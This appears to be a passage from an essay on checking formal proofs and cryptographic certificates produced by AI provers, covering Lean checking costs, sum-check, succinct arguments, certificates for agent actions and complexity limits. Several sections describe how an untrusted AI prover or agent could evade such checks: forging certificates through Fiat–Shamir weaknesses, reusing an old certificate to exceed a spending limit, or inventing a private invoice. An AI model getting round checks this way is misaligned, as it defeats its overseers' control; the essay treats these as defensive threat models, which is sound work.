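It is harder to tell how much checking time the rewriting saved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition in a five-hour run. (People run several kernels because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.) Con-leche had checked the original in only three minutes. But Rubinstein's run included Lean's two single-threaded kernels, so the five hours don't show that the shorter proof is slower to check. A fair comparison would run the same checker on both versions, on the same machine.

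Checking time probably won't fall 150-fold along with the line count. A checker working from a full export also has to check everything the proof takes from Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, over 30 times as many as the compact edition's code. One line of source can also expand into thousands of steps for the kernel. Someone minimizing lines will use Lean's most powerful automatic methods wherever they can, which shortens the source but not necessarily the detailed proof.

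The shorter version helps people more clearly than it helps checkers. Jay estimates that it corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with 250,000 for the original. Even so, no mathematician had read it all when it came out. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the original argument with the help of several AI systems. His second draft, dated November 22, has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, although checkers had accepted the whole proof several times by then.

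A project on a small part of the same problem shows how much the choice of method matters. On November 13, a week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, described a Lean proof that the hypothesis holds up to height 10⁸, which nobody had doubted. This range covers about 250 million zeros of the zeta function, counted outwards from the real axis. The proof has over six million modules and 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines. Building it took more than 240,000 CPU-hours on a supercomputer.

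The full Riemann hypothesis immediately implies this result and any similar result up to a greater height. It is a much stronger theorem, but its certificate is much smaller because its proof uses a general argument instead of working through the zeros region by region.

### Libraries of a billion lines

In October 2026, a month before the Riemann proof, de Moura warned that the current way of running external checkers would not scale to the largest new projects. His examples included Anthropic's Fermat proof and Tau Ceti, a fast-growing library that had already passed three million lines. A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, had more than 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of over a billion.

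The Riemann figures suggest at what size checking would become difficult. If everything grows in proportion to the number of lines, the export for a billion lines would take up about 3.5 terabytes. Con-leche would need about 200 thread-hours, or a little over three hours on 64 threads, which is still practical. But it would also need nearly three terabytes of memory, which only very large servers have. Nanoda would take more than a day on 80 threads, and a single-threaded kernel could take months.

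Repeated checks would add to the cost. An external checker currently starts from a full export, so changing one lemma means exporting and checking everything again. This is tolerable for a theorem that people check once, but not for a library that hundreds of AI agents edit every day.

De Moura names two remedies, and Lean's developers are working on both. One is a binary export format, which would be smaller and faster to read than the current text exports. The other is incremental checking, in which an external checker examines only what has changed and whatever depends on it. This could save a lot of work on a large library, but the checker would need a reliable record of what it had already accepted. Anyone able to alter that record could add a false theorem to it, so the record would become part of the trusted base.

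With either remedy, checking time still grows with the length of the proof, because a checker has to go through every new step at least once. Succinct arguments, which are short cryptographic certificates, can spare most users this work, but someone still has to process the whole proof to produce one.

### Do more capable provers write longer proofs?

If certificates grew quickly as AI systems became more capable, checking could eventually become too expensive for the people who most need it. The recent record sizes in Lean seem to suggest such growth. A stronger prover can attempt harder theorems, which tend to have longer proofs. It also writes each line with so little effort that there is little pressure to find a shorter proof. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems were already producing formal proofs of thousands of lines for competition problems,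 too long for people to understand easily.

But capability also helps shorten proofs. Gu and colleagues trained a language model, without human examples, to simplify such proofs. Claude helped write both the 17-million-line proof and its 76,000-line replacement. The length of a first proof is therefore a better measure of how much effort went into tidying it than of how long a proof the theorem needs. The largest certificates came from SAT solvers of 2016 and 2017, which were good at searching but couldn't invent a new mathematical theory. One of these, the Schur proof, takes up more than 30,000 times as much space as the Riemann export.

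These cases are a poor basis for predicting what would happen with safety proofs. They are all successes, so they provide no evidence about theorems whose proofs were too long for anyone to produce. Nobody knows the shortest possible proof of any of these results, and the compact Riemann proof may have been easy to find only because the long one already existed. Famous conjectures also attract attention partly because mathematicians suspect a deep reason behind them. A large program, by contrast, may be safe only because thousands of unrelated details happen to be right. There might then be no general argument to find, and the proof would have to cover the details one by one.

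Users can at least make the prover responsible for shortening its proofs, by rejecting any certificate that exceeds a fixed size or takes more than a fixed number of steps to check. These limits also stop a hostile prover from overwhelming users with enormous proofs, but they exclude some correct results. A limit of one million lines of source would have excluded the Riemann proof as it stood on November 20, but not the shorter version of November 25.

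## Checking a proof without reading all of it

Users can reduce the computation needed to check certificates instead of limiting their size. Each method adds something users have to trust, and the most powerful one assumes that the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems.

### Proving a checker correct and then running it

Proof by reflection systematically uses the proofs by computation that Lean allows. Someone writes a program that answers a certain kind of question, then proves once, in Lean, that the program's positive answers are always true. A run of the program can then replace a step-by-step proof. The input is the question, sometimes with a certificate, and the output is a Lean theorem.

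*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) uses reflection to import certificates into Lean from VeriPB, the proof system for yes-or-no variables and linear conditions. The direct method translates every line of a certificate into Lean proof steps, all of which the kernel must check. With reflection, a checker of about 1,800 lines reads the certificate, and the kernel needs only the theorem that the checker is sound and the fact that this run succeeded.

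The test problems were networks with a prime number of points. Each certificate shows that any set with more than a certain number of points includes two that are linked.

| Points in the network | Lines in the certificate | Direct method (seconds) | Reflection (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 29 | 233 | 19.9 | 0.9 |
| 37 | 554 | over 60 | 1.3 |
| 53 | 1,848 | over 60 | 3.5 |
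| 101 | 62,924 | over 60 | 200.5 |

The checker still reads every line, but it saves time because each line doesn't have to be expanded into many smaller steps that must all be kept in memory. For the largest network, checking took about seven times as long as solving.

The new assumption is that Lean's compiler works correctly, because Lean compiles the checker to machine code before running it. Lean lists this assumption among the theorem's axioms, so a check like Sutherland's would reveal it. Users who don't want to trust the compiler can have the kernel do the computation instead, but this is usually far slower.

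### Asking the prover random questions

The sum-check protocol can confirm a sum that is far too long for anyone to add up. *The Sum-Check Protocol*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a prover who claims to know the total of a polynomial's values over every 0/1 assignment of its variables. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ values to add.

A polynomial with two variables is enough to show the method. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*²*y* + *x* + 2*y*. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 2, 1 and 4, so the total is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 100. The checker confirms the total without computing the four values:

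1. The prover adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, *s*(*x*) = *x*² + 2*x* + 2. The checker confirms that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 2 + 5 = 7.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 4, and computes *s*(4) = 26. The prover must now show that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends *t*(*y*) = *g*(4, *y*) = 18*y* + 4. The checker confirms that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = 4 + 22 = 26.
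4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 3, and computes *t*(3) = 58. It then works out *g*(4, 3) directly, which is also 58, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 8. The true *s* would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a false one, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. At *x* = 4 this equals 30, while the true value is 26, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It could send 18*y* + 6, which gives 6 + 24 = 30. At *y* = 3 this equals 60, but the checker finds that *g*(4, 3) is 58 and rejects the claim.

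The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) explains that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Here the degree is 2 in *x* and 1 in *y*, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3%. With 100 variables, a degree of at most 10 in each, and a prime near 2¹²⁸ instead of 101, the probability is below one in 10³⁵.

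This bound holds for any prover, however powerful, as long as it can't predict the random numbers. The checker also has to compute one value of *g* on its own, which is easy if *g* has a short formula.

The same method can show that a logical formula has no solution. Replacing "not *x*" with 1 − *x* and "and" with multiplication turns the formula into a polynomial. The polynomial equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other combination of 0s and 1s, so its total over all combinations is the number of solutions. If the prime is larger than the number of combinations, a total of 0 means the formula has no solution. The exchange takes one round per variable, even if every ordinary refutation of the formula is enormous.

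The theorem IP = PSPACE, from 1992, extends this much further. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether a program with limited memory can ever reach a forbidden state. The theorem shows that a checker with little time can confirm the answer to any of these problems by questioning a prover.

Nobody uses the general protocol directly because even an honest prover has to do too much work. For an unsatisfiable formula, the prover must try every assignment. Czerner and colleagues calculate that a prover testing ten million assignments a second could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes, while SAT solvers can often handle millions of variables.

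One protocol's prover follows the steps of an actual solving method, the Davis–Putnam procedure of 1960. On 79 formulas, checking took about one ten-thousandth as long as checking the ordinary proofs from the same procedure. The amount of data sent also grew very slowly, and if that trend continues, a few kilobytes could replace a petabyte proof. But a modern solver was about 100,000 times faster than the protocol's prover, and nobody has yet extended the approach to modern solving methods.

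The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, shows how to rewrite a written proof so redundantly that any attempt to prove a false statement has errors throughout. The checker reads the same number of randomly chosen bits however long the proof is, and if the statement is false, it has at least an even chance of finding an error. Reading 100 such samples reduces the chance of finding no error to less than one in 10³⁰.

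This theorem isn't used directly either. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and someone has to produce and store it. The text must also stay fixed while the checker chooses where to look. If the prover kept the text and only answered questions about it, the prover could make up each answer to suit the question.

### Turning a long check into a short certificate

Succinct arguments use cryptography to fix the text in advance. The input is a computation, which can itself be the checking of a long proof, and the output is a short certificate that the computation gave the stated result. Many systems follow roughly these steps:

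1. The prover runs the computation and records every step as a row in a table.
2. It encodes the table as polynomials. If every row follows correctly from the one before, certain equations hold everywhere. If even one row is wrong, they fail at almost every point.
3. It applies a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short fingerprint. Nobody should be able to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint, so sending the fingerprint commits the prover to one table.
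4. It hashes everything it has sent so far to get the random points at which the checker will test the equations. This step, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, removes the need for a live conversation.
5. It supplies the values at those points, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.

*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) explains that most of the prover's work is committing to data and showing that the data is well formed. The fastest systems use the sum-check protocol to reduce both kinds of work.

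*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which run a program and produce a succinct proof that it ran correctly, so programmers don't have to write the equations by hand. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, although users can often turn this feature off to save time.

One program that can run inside a zkVM is a proof checker. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh had already built a system called zkPi that produces succinct proofs for a restricted version of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a course project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a full Lean checker inside SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct. The checker was nanoda, which later accepted the Riemann proof. These are their results for the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*:

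| Certificate | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | not applicable | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| Succinct argument | 2 minutes | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| Succinct argument with final compression | 16 minutes | 276 ms | 4 KB |

Checking the compressed certificate took about 100 times as long as checking the ordinary proof, so the method is a waste of effort for such a small theorem. But the certificate's size and checking time hardly varied across the three theorems tested. If this also holds for larger theorems, the compressed certificate would be quicker to check than any proof that takes Lean more than about a third of a second to check.

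Each user could check a certificate for the Riemann proof in less than a second, instead of the 37 thread-hours nanoda took to check the proof itself, but someone would have to produce the certificate first. Even without the final compression, Wang and colleagues needed about 46,000 times as long to produce a certificate as Lean needed to check the proof. At that ratio, producing the Riemann certificate would take a single machine like theirs almost 200 years. Many machines could share the work, and the ratio may differ for large proofs.

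Specialised provers are much faster. Succinct's *How Close Can Proving Get to Computing?* describes a system in which proving batches of standard hashes takes 250 times as much work as computing them. Hashing is very repetitive, so the overhead for a Lean checker would probably be higher. In November 2025, Succinct announced that it could produce proofs in real time for the Ethereum blockchain with 16 graphics processors. The method suits a blockchain because thousands of computers can check one certificate instead of each repeating the work.

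Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) also applied these methods to SAT solvers in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*. Their protocol, ZKUNSAT, hides the refutation of a formula, which is useful when the proof would expose a secret program. The protocol doesn't shorten the check, since the checker still takes part in every step.

In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) tried ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs from a 2002 SAT competition. ZKUNSAT certified 220, and the other 290 needed more than 32 gigabytes of memory. Their improved version certified about 62% more proofs than the original.

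*ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shortens the check by putting it inside a succinct argument. On ten formulas, checking was about 11 times faster on average than with ZKUNSAT, and the checker exchanged about 410 times less data. The prover used more memory, though, and Karthikeyan and colleagues report that ZK-ProVer sometimes needs ten times as much as ZKUNSAT.

### A larger trusted base

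With a succinct argument, users must trust both the cryptography and a lot of new code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* warns that a bug such as a wrong multiplication in one basic component silently invalidates every proof a zkVM produces. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a zkVM's proof concerns the compiled program, not its source code. If the compiler compiles the source incorrectly, users get a valid proof about a different program from the one they intended to run.

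Wang and colleagues describe a case where such a weakness mattered. Google had published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of cryptography without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the program Google had used to check the algorithm. It exploited them to make a valid proof that it knew an even better algorithm, although it had no such algorithm. The cryptography worked correctly, but the checking program accepted something it should have rejected.

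Formal proofs can remove some of these bugs. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues used Claude to prove in Lean that a succinct proof system is secure, although people still have to check the statements being proved.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach a succinct argument to important actions, such as approving an invoice or deploying code. The system that receives the action checks this certificate first and refuses the action if the check fails.

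An operator first writes the policy as a logical formula. A compiler turns it into a polynomial that equals 0 if the action complies and is positive otherwise. "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay only account 7 or account 9, and only in currency 1. For recipient *r* and currency *c*, the polynomial is

(*r* − 7)²(*r* − 9)² + (*c* − 1)².

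A payment to account 9 in currency 1 gives 0, but a payment to account 8 gives 1, so the agent can't certify the second payment. Gabbay's method also covers numerical limits, rules about every entry in a table, and step-by-step computations.

The certificate names the policy, the compiler version and the action, and contains a proof that some private data makes the polynomial equal 0. A bank could use it to confirm that a payment matches a confidential contract without seeing the contract. The payment system could check a simple rule like the one above without a certificate, so the proposal is more useful when the evidence is secret or takes a long time to check.

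Gabbay compares the proposal to proof-carrying code, in which Necula and Lee's host examines the code and gets a proof that covers every possible run. Under Gabbay's proposal, the receiver examines only one action and needs no access to the agent, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. The agent has to produce a new certificate for each action, and a certificate doesn't guarantee anything about what the agent will do next. Another difference is that proof-carrying code doesn't depend on cryptography.

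If the invoice is private and the policy requires only that some invoice match the payment, the agent can invent one. The policy should also require the supplier's digital signature, or some other link to a source that the agent doesn't control. The policy compiler is also part of the trusted base. Gabbay leaves it to future work to measure the resources needed to produce certificates.

### Certificates that cover everything before them

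Proof-carrying data can enforce rules about a sequence of actions, such as a daily spending limit. Each new certificate covers the latest step and confirms that the previous certificate was valid. *zkStruDul* (2025) describes zkVMs in which each step verifies a proof that all earlier steps were correct.

Suppose an agent may spend 100 dollars a day. After its first payment, of 30 dollars, a certificate confirms that the total is 30. After a second payment, of 50 dollars, a new certificate confirms that a valid certificate exists for 30, that 30 + 50 = 80, and that 80 is within the limit. The second certificate needn't be longer than the first, and the bank checks only the latest one, even after a thousand payments.

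The bank also has to know that the total is the latest one. An agent could use the same certificate, for a total of 30, as the starting point for two payments, 50 dollars to one shop and 60 dollars to another, and show each shop a valid history. So someone outside the agent's control has to record which certificate came last.

Proof-carrying data might also help with Lean libraries too large to recheck after every edit. Each edit would come with a certificate for the whole library, so nobody would have to trust a list of previously checked theorems. Producing these certificates would take a great deal of computation at present, and if one were forged, no later certificate could be trusted.

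### Provers that can break the cryptography

A succinct argument isn't sound in the strict sense used so far, because certificates for false statements exist. There are far more possible tables than fingerprints, so some tables must share a fingerprint. A prover that could find two such tables could commit to one and answer from the other. Users rely on provers being unable to find these false certificates.

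Succinct arguments, unlike ordinary formal proofs, become more dangerous to rely on as the prover becomes more capable, and nobody can confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of the AI system acting as the prover.

The main danger is that a prover will find a mathematical shortcut that people have missed. Without one, it would have to find two inputs with the same 256-bit fingerprint by trial and error, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

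In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard protocol could fail without anyone breaking its hash function. Their attack exploits the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes the "random" test points instead of receiving them from the checker. They built a program that computes the protocol's hash function and so can predict the test points. They could then produce a certificate that the checker would accept for a false statement about the program's output. The attack works whichever hash function the protocol uses. They could also rewrite any program so that it always behaved the same but they could certify a wrong output for it.

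In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the situations the cryptanalysis covers "highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to real-world attacks. This is reassuring when people choose the program for ordinary reasons, but less so when an untrusted AI system writes both the program and the certificate, because the system can contrive whatever situation it needs. Users are better protected if they choose the program themselves, such as a published Lean checker. If they use proof-carrying data, they can't simply ban programs that compute the protocol's hash function, because checking the previous certificate usually requires that function.

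AI systems are also becoming good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was a good time for AI to learn to do this, because the world is already choosing new cryptographic standards. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

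In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The statement shows that widely used cryptography can have flaws that are found only with more capable AI models. It isn't evidence that anyone can forge a certificate, because the companies don't identify the weak systems or mention succinct arguments.

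Some succinct arguments rest on safer assumptions than others. The final compression that Wang and colleagues used relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. *Frontiers and Open Problems*, another chapter of the online textbook, explains that the family of systems called STARKs relies only on hash functions, for which no comparable quantum attack is known. SP1's uncompressed certificates are STARKs. In the addition example, avoiding elliptic curves increases the certificate's size from 4 kilobytes to 5.6 megabytes, and the larger certificate still relies on the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

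Users can avoid cryptographic assumptions by querying the prover themselves, as in the sum-check example. The prover then has to answer each user separately, and for most practical problems, no known protocol keeps the prover's computation manageable.

Alternatively, the AI system could deliver an ordinary formal proof, and a company could check all of it and produce the succinct argument for everyone else. Users would then be assuming only that the company can't break the cryptography. They would also have to check that the argument came from the company, usually by verifying a digital signature, which depends on cryptography too.

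## Which properties have short proofs in principle

A succinct argument is short even when the proof behind it is long, but someone must first produce and process the long proof. This is impossible if even the shortest proof would need more storage than the world has. Whether a claim is likely to have a short proof depends first on its form.

### Witnesses and counterexamples

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow imagines an employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If such a group exists, a list of its members proves it, and a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, the obvious proof goes through every set of 300 users, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method.

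Claims of the form "there is a case" belong to the class NP if every true claim has a short certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, this means the time grows no faster than *n*ᵏ for some constant *k*, where *n* is the size of the problem. If *k* = 2, doubling the size makes the check take about four times as long. By contrast, a check that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long each time *n* grows by one.

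Claims that no case of some kind exists belong to coNP, the class in which every false claim has a short counterexample. Many safety claims are like this. For example, a single bad input would disprove the claim that no input of up to 1,000 bytes makes a program read outside its memory within a million steps.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve, not just check, in polynomial time. If P equals NP, then a computer can also find certificates for NP problems in polynomial time whenever they exist. The question of whether NP equals coNP is about whether "no" answers to these problems have short certificates too.

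Some "no case" claims certainly have short proofs. One example is the claim that 8053 is prime, meaning that no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give it. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt described a certificate for such claims. For 8053, it consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 8052 (2, 3, 11 and 61). The checker computes the remainders when several powers of 2 are divided by 8053, which repeated squaring makes fast.

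| Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 8052 | 1 |
| 8052 ÷ 2 = 4026 | 8052 |
| 8052 ÷ 3 = 2684 | 3497 |
| 8052 ÷ 11 = 732 | 2180 |
| 8052 ÷ 61 = 132 | 6694 |

The remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, ... when divided by 8053 repeat in a cycle. The first row shows that the length of the cycle divides 8052. If the cycle were shorter than 8052, its length would also divide one of the other four exponents, and that row would have a remainder of 1. So the cycle contains 8,052 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 8052. Since a power of 2 shares no factor greater than 1 with an odd number, none of these remainders shares one with 8053. This proves that 8053 is prime without a search through possible factors. For very large numbers, the certificate also has to prove that the listed factors are prime, but it stays short.

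### Cook and Reckhow's theorem

A propositional tautology is a formula, such as "*x* or not *x*", that is true for all values of its true-or-false variables. A formula has no solution exactly when its negation is a tautology, so a SAT solver's refutation of a formula also proves that the formula's negation is a tautology. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) asked whether there is a proof system in which every tautology has a short proof.

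Cook and Reckhow's idea of a proof system is very broad. The survey *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* defines it as a checker that runs in polynomial time, accepts at least one proof of every tautology and never accepts a proof of anything else. The proofs don't have to look anything like logic. Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length exactly when NP = coNP.

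Any coNP claim translates in polynomial time into a formula that is a tautology exactly when the claim is true. If every tautology had a short proof, that proof would be a short certificate for the original claim, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and the program that checks these certificates is a proof system.

Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then for every checker, some tautologies have no short proofs. Proving that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, computers could quickly recognise false claims as well as true ones, and all three classes would be the same. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP is still open, so nobody has yet proved that NP and coNP differ. AI systems have recently settled several other famous questions in the field,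 including the Unique Games Conjecture, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's results as of early October, has no title about NP versus coNP.

Two later AI results bear more directly on which properties have short proofs. The exponential-time hypothesis was that solving SAT problems with three alternatives per clause takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. OpenAI refuted it in October. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length, and the exponent in its running time is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*. When a formula is unsatisfiable, a record of the algorithm's run certifies this, so very large unsatisfiable formulas of this kind have shorter certificates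 than the hypothesis had led people to expect, though still not polynomial ones.

This makes no difference to certificates anyone could use. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in complexity theory so far, but says it provides no technique for handling the full power of computation. He doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine" in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson doesn't guess whether a proof will come within a week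 or a year. He says the refutation in October lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the November result raised it to 96%.

### Pigeons and holes

Mathematicians can already show that some tautologies have no short proof in particular proof systems. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle. If 20 pigeons share 19 holes, at least two must be in the same hole, as anyone can see by counting.

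A SAT encoding of this problem uses 380 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Each variable is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Twenty clauses require each pigeon to be in at least one hole. Another 3,610 rule out two pigeons sharing a hole, for example "pigeon 1 is not in hole 5, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 5". No assignment of the variables satisfies all the clauses.

Ordinary SAT solving amounts to a proof system called resolution, which has one rule: from "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*", conclude "*A* or *B*". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proofs for the pigeonhole formulas has no polynomial upper bound. Worrell shows in Oxford lecture notes that the length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

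A later version of the argument first shows that any resolution refutation of the pigeonhole problem must contain at least one very long clause, which mentions a fixed share of all the variables. If a refutation had only a few long clauses, one could put a few pigeons in well-chosen holes so that all the long clauses became true and dropped out. The remaining clauses would refute a smaller pigeonhole problem without using any long clause, which the first step rules out. So every refutation has a huge number of long clauses.

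Cook and Reckhow describe a short proof, in a system that allows new definitions, that 20 pigeons cannot fit in 19 holes without two sharing one. The proof assumes that they can. If a pigeon other than the last one is in the last hole, the proof moves it to the last pigeon's hole. It then removes the last pigeon and the last hole, which leaves 19 pigeons in 18 holes, still with no two sharing. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction.

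To write this formally, the prover defines a new variable for each remaining pigeon *i* and hole *j*, meaning "pigeon *i* is in hole *j*, or pigeon *i* is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole *j*". Without these variables, this version of the proof would have to write out every definition in full. The formulas would triple in length each round and be nearly 400 million times as long after 18 rounds. With them, the length of the whole proof grows at most in proportion to *n*⁵ for *n* pigeons.

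Haken notes that resolution has polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole formulas if it is allowed to introduce new definitions. The DRAT and LRAT formats, which solvers already use, allow this, so solvers could in principle write short certificates for these formulas. They rarely do, because they would have to invent the right definitions.

Cutting planes, the system that VeriPB uses, makes the proof even simpler because it can express counting arguments. If each variable is 1 when true and 0 when false, the variables for each pigeon add up to at least 1, and those for each hole add up to at most 1. Adding the 20 inequalities for the pigeons shows that all the variables sum to at least 20, but adding the 19 for the holes shows that they sum to at most 19, which is a contradiction.

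If the problem states only that no two pigeons share a hole, the prover has to derive the inequality for each hole. For three pigeons, it can add, divide by 2 and round, as in the example of the three linked computers. It can then include the other pigeons one at a time in a similar way. The length of the proof is still polynomial in the number of pigeons.

The choice of proof system can matter more than the prover's skill. Even a superintelligent prover restricted to resolution would fail to prove the pigeonhole principle for a large enough number of pigeons, because no resolution proof of usable length exists, while a simple program that can use addition in its proofs would succeed. People who require certificates should choose a system that allows more kinds of reasoning than they expect to need, even though this makes the checker somewhat larger.

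Changing the proof system does not always make such a difference. Cook and Reckhow show that a computer can translate proofs between any two standard textbook systems of propositional logic with only polynomial growth in length. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that some valid formulas have no short proofs in cutting planes either. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that every conventional system has such formulas.

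### Very long runs and clever opponents

Claims about what a system will ever do can be harder than coNP claims. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and it might go through most of them before it reaches a bad one. In that case the run to the bad state is far too long to write down, so even a false safety claim may lack a short counterexample.

Claims about an opponent can be just as hard to prove. Suppose a defender says it can always stop an attacker who has ten options at each of 50 moves. A proof by cases would need a reply to each of the 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of attacks.

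Both kinds of claim belong to PSPACE, which includes everything in NP and coNP. If every true PSPACE claim had a short certificate, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which few complexity theorists believe. Users could still check such claims by questioning the prover, but the prover might have to do an impossible amount of computation.

Many individual claims are much easier to prove than the worst case. For example, a program might use 100 bits to store a number that starts at 0, grows by 2 at each step, and returns to 0 after the largest even number that fits. Its bad states are the odd numbers. The program can run for 2⁹⁹ steps without repeating a state, but "the number is even" is an inductive invariant that a checker can confirm at once. It holds at the start, each step preserves it, and it rules out every bad state. If each step scrambled the bits in a complicated way, there might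 be no short description of the states the program can reach, and no short invariant either.

Some kinds of true claims can't always have short certificates, whatever the answer to P versus NP. One example is the claim that two text-search patterns match exactly the same strings, when the patterns can include a shorthand for "this part twice". The shorthand can be nested, so a short pattern can describe extremely long strings. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that deciding such claims can take an exponential amount of memory. If every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, a computer could decide them all with a polynomial amount of memory, by trying each possible certificate and reusing the same memory each time.

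### Theorems with no limit on proof length

In general mathematics, no computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, bounds the length of the theorem's shortest proof.

This follows from Alan Turing's proof in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take a fixed set of true axioms strong enough to describe how computers work, and suppose there were a limit: every provable statement with *n* symbols has a proof of at most *b*(*n*) symbols, where a computer can calculate *b*(*n*). One could then decide whether any program *P* stops:

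1. Write down the statement "*P* stops", count its symbols and calculate *b*(*n*).
2. Go through every text of up to *b*(*n*) symbols and check whether it is a proof of the statement.
3. If one of them is, *P* stops. If none is, *P* runs forever, because a program that stops has a proof of this, namely a record of its run.

Turing showed that this is impossible, so *b* can't exist. Whatever formula someone proposes as a limit, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it.

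A proof that P = NP wouldn't change this. As Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) explains, it would mean that computers could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a short enough one. The search would still take at least as long as writing the proof out.

Some true claims of the form "*P* never stops" have no proof from the chosen axioms. If every such claim had a proof, one could run *P* while searching for a proof that it never stops. Eventually either *P* would stop or the search would find a proof, so this method would decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. For real computers, whose memory is finite, the only obstacle is the length of the proof.

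### Stronger axioms

Adding an axiom can make some of these proofs drastically shorter. Kurt Gödel pointed this out in 1936, and it is now called Gödel's speed-up.

If no proof in set theory with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols reaches a contradiction, then set theory can prove this, since there are only finitely many texts to rule out. But results by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák imply that even the shortest proof of this fact in set theory is astronomically long. With the added axiom that set theory is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, the fact follows in a few lines.

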